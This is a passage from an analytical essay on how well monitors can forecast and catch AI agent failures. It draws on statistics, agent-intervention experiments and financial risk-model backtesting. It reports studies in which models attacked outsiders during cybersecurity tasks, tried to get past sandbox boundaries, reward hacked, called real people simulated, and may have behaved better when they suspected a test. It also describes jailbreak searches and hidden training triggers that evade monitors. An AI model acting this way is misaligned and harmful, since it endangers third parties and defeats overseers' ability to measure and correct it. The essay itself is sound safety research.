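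A developer can reduce the data needed by assuming that contexts resemble one another. A logistic regression like the one in AISI's earlier experiment estimates a baseline and one effect for each of 20 features. A rough rule of thumb in statistics is to have ten failures per effect, which would be 200 here. The incidents at AISI and Anthropic provided 17 failing runs. Such a regression also assumes that each feature multiplies the odds of failure by the same amount regardless of the other features. The replays suggest otherwise, since the same reminder had different effects at different distances. Adding an effect for every pair of features would bring the total to 210 effects, which would require about 2,100 failures under the same rule.

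### Why no guarantee can cover every context

More data would not completely solve this. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, uses past cases to calculate a range that will contain the next outcome, such as the damage a run does, with a chosen probability. The methods assume little more than that the new case comes from the same population as the old ones. But the probability is an average over contexts, so ranges that are right 99% of the time could be wrong in all of the most dangerous 1% of contexts.

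A developer would prefer a promise that holds in each context x:

P(outcome falls in the range, given context x) ≥ 1 − α

where α is 0.01 for a 99% guarantee. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021), Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani examine how much of this is possible without assumptions about how outcomes depend on context. Earlier work had shown that if contexts vary so finely that none ever recurs, a method that always keeps this promise must give ranges that are infinitely wide on average. The range then rules out nothing.

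The reason is easier to see when each run either fails or doesn't. Suppose 100 runs take place, each in a different context, and ten runs fail. Every context may have had a one-in-ten chance of causing a failure, or ten contexts may have been certain to cause one and the other 90 safe. The data would look the same in both cases, even with a billion runs, if no context came up twice.

Foygel Barber and her colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, which covers only groups of contexts that make up at least a share δ of all uses. They proved that this hardly helps, because the ranges must still be at least as wide, on average, as the narrowest that could offer an average guarantee of 1 − αδ. If a developer wants ranges to be right 99% of the time in every group that makes up at least one use in 1,000, then αδ is 0.00001, and the ranges must be at least as wide as for an average guarantee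 of 99.999%. Ranges that are wrong only once in 100,000 uses are enough because, even if all the errors fall in one group of that size, the group's error rate is only 1%.

An AI developer can do two things that the theorem does not cover. One is to run the same context again, as AISI and Anthropic did. The other is to make assumptions, though the forecast is then only as good as those assumptions. McNeil and Frey, for example, assumed that market shocks have the same distribution every day once they are divided by volatility, which let them learn about a turbulent day from calm ones.

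Developers can also partly address this problem without such assumptions by naming a limited number of groups in advance and checking each one separately. The groups might include cybersecurity tests with open internet access and coding agents with permission to delete files. With ten groups and a target of at most one failure in 10,000, this takes about 30,000 failure-free trials per group, or 300,000 in all. That is expensive but possible for short tasks.

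A group guarantee still covers only the average within the group. Ten of AISI's 122 runs failed (8%), so a guarantee of a failure rate below 10% for the challenge as a whole would have held for these runs, even though Mythos 5 failed in 21% of its own. Choosing the right groups requires knowing beforehand which distinctions will matter. Every such guarantee also assumes that future uses come from the same population as past ones.

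### New models, new tools and attackers

A new model breaks that assumption at once. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, in which the agent could attack an outsider whom the task did not include. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to such an outsider, and the main reason it gave in the other runs for not doing so:

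| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
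| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Every model was given the same contexts, but the failure rate fell by a factor of about 200 from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. Among OpenAI's models it rose with each release, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. A monitor that estimated the risk of these challenges from GPT-5.5's results would have badly underestimated it for the two later models.

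Some of the low figures are less reassuring given the reasons in the last column. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack in 500 runs, but mostly because it met or expected obstacles. A new tool that removed an obstacle, for example by making accounts easy to create, could raise its rate without any change in the model. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because about three quarters of its runs ran out of room for text and ended early.

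Anthropic's simulation of similar challenges produced very different rates. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The simulation counted a broader set of actions than the other study, including faking an identity, and the program that built its scenarios tried to draw out misconduct. Both studies found Mythos 5 far worse than its successors, but Mythos 5.1's rate was about 100 times as high in the simulation as in the other study. The ranking of models therefore seems to transfer between settings much better than the rate.

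Attackers deliberately break patterns by looking for contexts that the monitor fails to flag. If the monitor misses 1% of dangerous prompts and the misses are independent, an attacker who tries 300 different prompts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Attackers can also automate the search. In February 2026, AISI described a technique that generates jailbreaks that work widely against the best-defended systems. Someone who tampers with a model's training could also make it fail on a hidden trigger that no observer could feasibly distinguish from ordinary text.

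### Models that suspect a test

Patterns learned in tests may also fail because the model recognises the test. In only 2% of runs of the simulated challenges did Mythos 5 consider that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's later models raised the possibility much more often. Their better conduct could come from better training or from recognising what the researchers were measuring, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

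A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use because it suspects the test isn't real. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. It might have attacked targets that it would leave alone in practice, so its 32% could be too high. But calling a situation fake is weak evidence that a model's misconduct is harmless, since Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated during the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model described real work as a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic.

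Both errors cause problems for a monitor. If it learns from tests in which models behave well because they suspect they are being tested, it will underestimate the risk of the same contexts in real use. OpenAI's replays of real conversations largely avoid this problem for chat, because the models rarely took them for tests. The problem is harder to avoid for cybersecurity work, where even real exercises often contain simulated networks and invented companies.

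### From mild failures to severe ones

The cyber-test incidents provide some evidence on how well mild failures predict severe ones, and much of it suggests they predict them poorly. The Decoder reported that in AISI's July research on cheating, GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Despite these similar rates, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deliver malicious code in 7% of runs in the later simulated challenges, while GPT-5.5 did so in none.

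Anthropic's simulations allow a similar comparison across eight of its models. One scenario measured how often a model tried to get past the boundary of its sandbox during ordinary technical work, and another measured how often it did something severely harmful in a cybersecurity challenge. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate in the first scenario, 70%, but its rate in the second was 27%. Mythos 5.1 never tried to get past the boundary in the first scenario, yet it did something severely harmful in 33% of the challenges. The rank correlation between the two measures is exactly zero. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but among these eight, the first measure would not have helped a developer choose the safest model for cybersecurity work.

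Ability is probably part of the explanation. Anthropic scored its models on *biased reasoning*, which means reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on with a task. Opus 4.6 had a worse average than Mythos 5, but it took severely harmful actions in only 21% of the simulated challenges, while Mythos 5 did so in 82%. A model may be willing to do harm but lack the skill to get far. The most serious failures also take several steps, and small differences at each step compound. A model that continues from each stage of an attack to the next 90% of the time will complete four such steps in about 66% of runs, compared with about 6% if it continues 50% of the time. All the models in AISI's simulated challenges often investigated an outsider, which is the mildest stage, so monitoring only that stage would have given little indication of which models would go on to attack.

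Mild failures did reveal what kind of severe failure to expect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the company's reports on earlier models had already described both problems behind the incidents, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. There is also experimental evidence that mild failures can lead to severe ones. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in a way that encouraged *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score. In a simplified simulation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary models ever did.

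However, a forecaster has to choose the right mild failure to track, and it may be an uncommon one. Anthropic looked for biased reasoning in the training of Mythos 5 and flagged about 2% of task attempts late in training, slightly fewer than the 2.5% for Mythos 5.1, which behaved much better. The largest category, at 42% of Mythos 5's flagged attempts, was reasoning that the tests would not check for a violation. Treating a situation as unreal, which most resembled the model's conduct in the incidents, made up 0.5%. A separate search found that Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour this way in about one training attempt in 4,000. A million attempts would contain 250 such cases, enough to count, but Anthropic searched for them only after the incidents.

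## What a monitor gains and how it can falsely reassure

A monitor that can't recognise a new kind of failure may still catch most of the familiar ones. Whether that makes people safer depends on how they respond to its flags, and on which other precautions they drop because they have it.

### What the flags catch

In the earlier worked example, people used a model 100 million times. About 1,000 failures came from 100,000 uses in risky contexts, and about ten came from all the rest. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the risky uses and 1% of the ordinary ones:

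| | Flagged uses | Failures among them | Unflagged uses | Failures among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky contexts | 90,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 100 |
| All other contexts | 999,000 | 0.1 | 98,901,000 | about 10 |
| All uses | 1,089,000 | about 900 | 98,911,000 | about 110 |

The monitor flags about 1% of uses, which include 89% of failures. If staff checked 1.09 million uses at random instead, they would find about 11 failures, not 900. If they can stop every flagged failure, the total falls from about 1,010 to 110. The monitor only has to recognise a risky context, not predict which run in that context will fail, which seems to be very hard early in a run.

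However, only about one flag in 1,200 is a true alarm. That rate would make the monitor nearly useless for minor errors, but it can be good enough for catastrophes. If each failure did $1 million of damage, acting on a flag would prevent about $830 of damage on average, so any response that cost less would be worthwhile. An automatic second check might cost a few cents. Human review is much more expensive, since one person spending a minute on each flag would need about nine years of full-time work to review them all.

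### Why most alarms are false

The share of true alarms follows from Bayes' theorem:

chance that a flagged use fails = failure rate × share of failures flagged ÷ share of all uses flagged

In the example, the share of flags that are true is 1/99,000 × 0.89 ÷ 0.0109, or about 1 in 1,200. With the same monitor, this share falls as the model gets safer. If developers made every failure ten times rarer, only about one flag in 12,000 would be true.

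When people judge how likely an alarm is to be real, they tend to overlook how rare the event is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to software that detects hackers. In its example, a small computer network logs a million records a day, of which 20 belong to two intrusions. Even if the software catches every intrusion, it must wrongly flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

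Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore such alarms. He cites research on power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggests that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. Nobody had yet tested this with intrusion alarms. If staff who monitor AI systems react the same way, they would stop taking the monitor in the worked example seriously almost at once.

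A more accurate monitor would help only up to a point. Even if it never flagged an ordinary use, only one flag in 100 would be followed by a failure, because 99 in 100 risky uses go well. Intrusion detection systems don't have this limit because they detect attacks that have already begun.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly and that ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It proposes that staff wait for some time before they act. Waiting may be reasonable when a hacker is likely to set off more alarms, but it's a poor policy for an agent whose next step could delete a database.

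Low base rates also make the absence of an alarm look more meaningful than it is. Axelsson notes that when intrusions are rare, an event without an alarm is almost certainly harmless, however bad the detector. In the worked example, 99.9999% of unflagged uses go well. This doesn't prove that the monitor works, because the figure would still be 99.999% if the monitor were broken and never flagged anything.

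### When responding to an alarm does harm

The worked example has so far assumed that responding to a flag stops the failure and does no damage. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with AI agents in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small language model as a critic to read an agent's run step by step and predict whether it would fail. On tasks not seen in training, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, the same as the monitor in the worked example.

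When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system did one of two things. It either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a run of up to 15 actions. The researchers tried each response with the critic's raw probabilities and with corrected ones, which made four versions. The table gives each agent's success rate alone and then with the best of the four:

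| Agent | Multi-step questions | General assistant tasks | Simulated household tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0%, then 54.7% | 18.9%, then 14.5% | 5.8%, then 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3%, then 70.3% | 34.4%, then 31.1% | 14.7%, then 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0%, then 38.5% | 46.7%, then 16.7% | 16.1%, then 16.6% |

The critic never helped on the first two kinds of task, and it lowered MiniMax-M2.1's performance by at least 25 percentage points on each. It helped a little on the household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed without it. Only the gain for Qwen-3-8B was clearly larger than chance would explain.

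Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple formula:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Here p is the agent's failure rate without the critic, r is the share of failures that the critic turns into successes, and d is the share of successes that it turns into failures. Intervening helps only if p exceeds d/(r + d). In a pilot of 50 household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d was about 56%. The failure rate was above the threshold of about 82%, so the formula correctly predicted a gain. For MiniMax-M2.1, d was 7.3 times as large as r, so the critic would help only on tasks that the agent failed more than 88% of the time.

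Much of the harm seems to come from the interruption itself. On the multi-step questions, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 49% of the time when it was interrupted at random, as often as the critic interrupted it, compared with 51% with the critic in the same test. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions at the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. Even a perfect critic, which intervened only in runs that were going to fail, would have raised success by just 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11.

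The AUROC of 0.94 may also overstate how well the critic predicted failure. It comes from only 21 tasks, and Vasudev and colleagues don't report how well the critic separated good and bad runs of the same task. As with other monitors, its scores may mostly have reflected how hard each task was. That would help explain why it did little better than random interruptions.

For catastrophes, the formula must also include how much worse a disaster is than a lost task. If a disaster is L times as bad, intervening is worthwhile when p × r × L is greater than (1 − p) × d. In the worked example, about 1 in 1,200 flagged uses fails. If the response is to halt the run, r and d are both 100%, so halting is worthwhile when a disaster is more than about 1,200 times as bad as a lost task. With the r and d from the household pilot, a disaster would have to be more than about 5,600 times as bad. Halting can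 therefore be better than giving a hint that the agent may ignore or misunderstand. Pausing for approval would be better still if the agent could then continue as though it had not been interrupted.

### How fewer failures can mean more harm

The monitor can also do harm by leading people to drop other precautions. Suppose the worked example also includes 1,000 uses of a kind nobody knows about. They look ordinary, so the monitor flags only 1% of them. One in ten of the 1,000 fails, and each failure does 100 times as much harm as a familiar one.

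Suppose that before the developer had a monitor, a general review caught half of all failures, whatever their kind. Nobody can read 100 million conversations, so this might be a rule that a person must approve every irreversible action. The table counts one familiar failure as one unit of harm and assumes that staff stop every flagged failure:

| | Neither | Review only | Monitor only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
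| Familiar failures not caught | 1,010 | 505 | 110 | 55 |
| Unknown failures not caught | 100 | 50 | 99 | 49.5 |
| All failures not caught | 1,110 | 555 | 209 | about 104 |
| Total harm | 11,010 | 5,505 | about 10,010 | about 5,005 |

If the monitor replaces the review, the number of uncaught failures falls by more than 60%, but total harm rises by about 80%. The developer could easily make this swap in good faith. On a test set made from past failures, the monitor would catch 89% and the review only 50%, and the review is probably slow and annoying. The developer's records would contain no evidence against the swap until one of the unknown failures happened.

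The reversal depends on four assumptions, and changing any one of them far enough removes it:

- **Severity.** The unknown failures must be more than about eight times as harmful as the familiar ones.
- **Appearance.** The monitor must flag fewer than about 46% of the unknown uses.
- **The old review.** It must catch more than about 5% of the unknown failures. If it was also blind to them, nothing is lost by dropping it.
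- **Replacement.** The review must get worse because of the monitor.

Keeping the review alongside the monitor removes the reversal, and total harm is about 9% lower than with the review alone. The benefit is small because almost all the remaining harm comes from failures that the monitor can't detect. But if staff relax because they have a monitor, and the review's catch rate falls from 50% to below 45%, total harm will be higher than it was without the monitor.

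The assumption that staff stop every flagged failure favours the monitor. Axelsson's argument suggests they might ignore many of its alarms. If they stop fewer than about 62% of the flagged failures, the monitor loses even its advantage in the number of failures.

These numbers show that false reassurance can outweigh a monitor's benefits, but they don't measure how often it does. Finance has a much longer record than AI of low readings that misled people.

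### The Swiss franc in January 2015

From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank capped the franc's value by refusing to let a euro cost less than 1.20 francs. By early January 2015, the exchange rate was just above that floor and hardly moving. On 15 January the bank abandoned the policy, and the franc rose by about 16% in a day.

Danielsson (2015), in *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, ran six standard risk models on the exchange rate to see how they would have handled the jump. Daily figures are on his companion page, also called *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models* (2015). They give each model's 99% loss limit for a holding of 1,000 euros:

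| Model | Limit for 15 January | Limit for 19 January |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GARCH with normal shocks | €1.71 | €123.48 |
| GARCH with fat-tailed shocks | €2.10 | €218.01 |
| Extreme value theory without volatility | €13.90 | €15.89 |

The loss on 15 January was about €144, or 84 times the first GARCH limit. The GARCH limits had mostly been falling in the days before because the exchange rate was barely moving. Two trading days after the shock, the same models gave enormous limits. Danielsson argues that these were just as wrong, since the danger had come from the gap between the fixed rate and the market's valuation, and the jump had closed that gap.

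With normal shocks, GARCH gave the jump a probability too small for the computer to calculate. With fat-tailed shocks, it implied one such move in 2.1 million years according to the article, or 14 million according to the companion page. Extreme value theory gave a much more reasonable estimate of about once a century. That estimate used raw returns from the previous 1,000 days, which included the turbulent months before the bank fixed the rate. With only the last 500 days, the estimate was about once in 4,900 years. In this case, giving less weight to current conditions produced a better estimate.

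Danielsson distinguishes actual risk from perceived risk, which models estimate from recent prices. When something keeps prices stable, perceived risk falls even if actual risk is growing. AI monitors could give the same false reassurance when practical obstacles hold back misconduct, as such obstacles did for GPT-5.5 in AISI's simulated challenges.

Several economists have asked whether better information was available. In *SNB's Danthine*, an article on Risk.net, the central bank's vice-chairman Jean-Pierre Danthine calls it narrow-minded to say that nobody could have predicted the surge, since the policy was "absolutely certain" to end. That is a weak reply, because traders needed to know roughly when it would end. Option prices are better evidence, because people buy options to protect themselves against a jump. Hertrich and Zimmermann (2017), in *On the Credibility of the Euro/Swiss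 Franc Floor*, found that shortly before the floor broke, these prices implied a probability of up to about 50% that it would. *The discontinuation of the EUR/CHF minimum exchange rate in January 2015* (2017) found only that the floor became somewhat less credible as the rate approached 1.20.

Jermann also used option prices, but estimated in August 2014 that the policy had a 95% chance of surviving the next three months. The estimates use different dates and methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Estimates based on option prices also tend to overstate the probability of a break, because investors pay extra for insurance against bad outcomes. Still, option traders considered a break possible when the volatility models showed no such risk. Those models failed because they relied on recent price moves alone, and a monitor with more of the context could have done better. But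 an analyst in 2014 would still have had to choose between estimates that ranged from worrying to reassuring.

### Calm periods before banking crises

The danger in the Swiss case already existed, and the calm hid it. Calm may also create danger ("stability is destabilizing," as the economist Hyman Minsky summed it up), because people who feel safe take more risks.

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested it on data from 60 countries, covering 259 banking crises. The stock market data go back to 1800 for Britain and the United States. For each country and year, they measured volatility from monthly stock returns and compared it with the country's long-run trend, estimated from earlier years only. They then used a logistic regression to test whether unusually high or low volatility over the previous five years made a crisis more likely, controlling for income,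 inflation, government debt and the quality of political institutions.

Once the researchers included these other factors, the level of volatility did not predict crises, but long calm periods did. When volatility was 1% below its trend, the probability of a crisis was 1.01% higher. Both figures seem to be percentage points, which would make this a large effect, since a typical rich country has a banking crisis only about once in 37 years. The effect was weaker for volatility over the past year (0.64%) or the past ten years (0.84%). The researchers suggest that people need a few years of calm to become overconfident, but no longer find the calm unusual after a decade.

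Other data support the proposed mechanism. In 37 countries since the 1960s, lending grew too fast after long calm periods. In 31 countries since the 1980s, financial firms also took on more debt relative to their own capital. Some of this may be automatic, because many banks set their limits with risk models that allow larger positions when the volatility reading is lower. This is closer than the Swiss case to the worked example's false reassurance, because people responded to a low reading by giving up some of their protection.

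Something else, such as cheap credit, could cause both the calm and the later crisis. The study also doesn't show that calm is more dangerous than turbulence, because its estimate for high volatility was too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect. In the 2016 version of *Learning from history*, the same researchers found that volatility had little effect on currency crises, the kind most like the Swiss shock.

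### How to check a monitor

Developers can check whether a monitor is reliable by comparing its actual performance with its claimed performance, as banks and their regulators do with risk models. They should first fix the alarm threshold, before they see the results, as De Negri and colleagues did in their tests of early warning. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds on the same 100 questions, and success rates ranged from 43% to 54%. With so few questions, each rate has a standard error of about five points. If someone picked the best threshold afterwards and reported only its result, that result would partly reflect luck.

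The next step is to audit a random sample of unflagged uses, because the flagged ones can't show what the monitor misses. This is hard when failures are rare. In the worked example with the unknown failures, about one unflagged use in 470,000 fails. An auditor who read 30,000 of them would have a 94% chance of finding no failures, and by the rule of thumb for zero events, that result would still be consistent with almost 10,000 failures. Auditors can do better by sampling more heavily where a new kind of failure seems likely, such as among uses with new tools or scores just below the threshold, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. They can also look for near misses, since there are ten times as many uses of the unknown kind as failures, and a careful auditor might recognise one as dangerous even though it went well.

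#### Counting misses

For a bank, a miss is a day when the loss exceeds the model's limit. For an AI monitor, it is a failure in an unflagged use. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, devised a standard test of whether there are too many or too few. If a model promises a miss rate of p, and x misses occur in n cases, the test statistic is

2 × ln[(q/p)^x × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^(n − x)]

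where q is the actual miss rate, x/n. The statistic is zero when the two rates match, and it exceeds 3.8 about 5% of the time if the model is accurate. In the worked example, the developer would forecast 110 misses, but the unknown failures would raise the number to 209. The statistic would be about 70, which is overwhelming evidence that something is wrong.

That assumes the developer finds every miss. A bank knows what it lost each day, but an AI failure can go unnoticed, which makes the monitor look better than it is. If the developer found only half of the 209 misses, it would count slightly fewer than forecast. The developer could stage some failures among the unflagged uses to estimate roughly what share of real ones it is likely to find.

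Regulators decide in advance how much more capital a bank must hold if its losses exceed its risk limit too often. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) describes the American rules. Losses should exceed a 99% limit on about 2.5 of 250 trading days, and each such day counts as a miss. A bank with four or fewer misses multiplies its average risk estimate by three to set its required capital. The multiplier rises with each further miss and reaches four at ten misses, when regulators judge the model inaccurate. An AI developer could similarly commit to restoring a general review after a certain number of misses.

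A year of data is often too little to expose a bad model. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) reports that if a bank's limits are wrong on 3% of days instead of the promised 1%, Kupiec's test, which counts those days, detects the problem only about 65% of the time with one year of data and about 90% with two. Lopez simulated markets in which volatility followed a GARCH process and tested a model that had the right long-run variance but treated variance as constant. The model passed the count test in 79% of the simulations. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model makes good use of context.

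#### Testing whether misses cluster

A model can have the right number of misses overall and still fail when people need it most. *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) therefore tests forecasts against conditions at the time as well as on average. The test compares the chance of a miss on the day after a miss with the chance on other days. The two should be equal if the model properly accounts for current conditions.

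In Campbell's example, a limit should have misses on 5% of days and does overall, but the rate is 20% on days after a miss and 4.2% on other days. The overall rate is correct, so the count test has nothing to detect. Christoffersen's test detects the problem in 56% of simulated years, but it can overlook other patterns because it compares only consecutive days. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2003) uses the time between misses instead. If misses are independent, the chance of another doesn't depend on how long it has been since the last. Clustered misses produce too many short gaps and too many long ones. In one comparison that Campbell cites, this test detected a bad model 46% of the time, compared with 28% for Christoffersen's earlier test.

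Christoffersen and Pelletier also describe a study of six large American banks that had fewer misses than expected. But the misses were large and seemed to cluster in time and across banks. A regulator who only counted the misses would have thought the banks were cautious.

Consecutive uses of an AI system usually come from unrelated people, so it makes more sense for a monitor to look for clusters by week, model, tool or account. If the 110 expected misses were spread evenly over a year, there would be about two a week. A week with ten or more misses would occur by chance about once in 14,000 weeks, so even one would be a strong sign of a new failure mode or a jailbreak spreading among users. This check can reveal a problem long before the yearly total looks unusual.

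#### Weighting misses by severity

Counting misses gives a trivial miss the same weight as a disaster. Lopez proposed a score that adds, for each miss, 1 plus the square of the amount by which the loss exceeded the limit. One of his comparisons was between the true model and one that used a weighted average of recent squared returns. The true model did better on the count in 52% of simulations and on his score in 75%.

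The weighted score is harder to interpret. Campbell explains that judging whether a score is too high requires assuming how large losses usually are, so a bad score may mean only that this assumption was wrong. He considers such scores more useful for comparing two models than for judging one. Catastrophes make the problem worse because a single extreme event can dominate the total.

The developer in the worked example needs a comparison, however, because the monitor does better than the old review when measured by number of failures but worse when measured by harm. The developer would see this only after finding some of the unknown failures and judging how bad they were, which is a reason to keep the review running while gathering that evidence.
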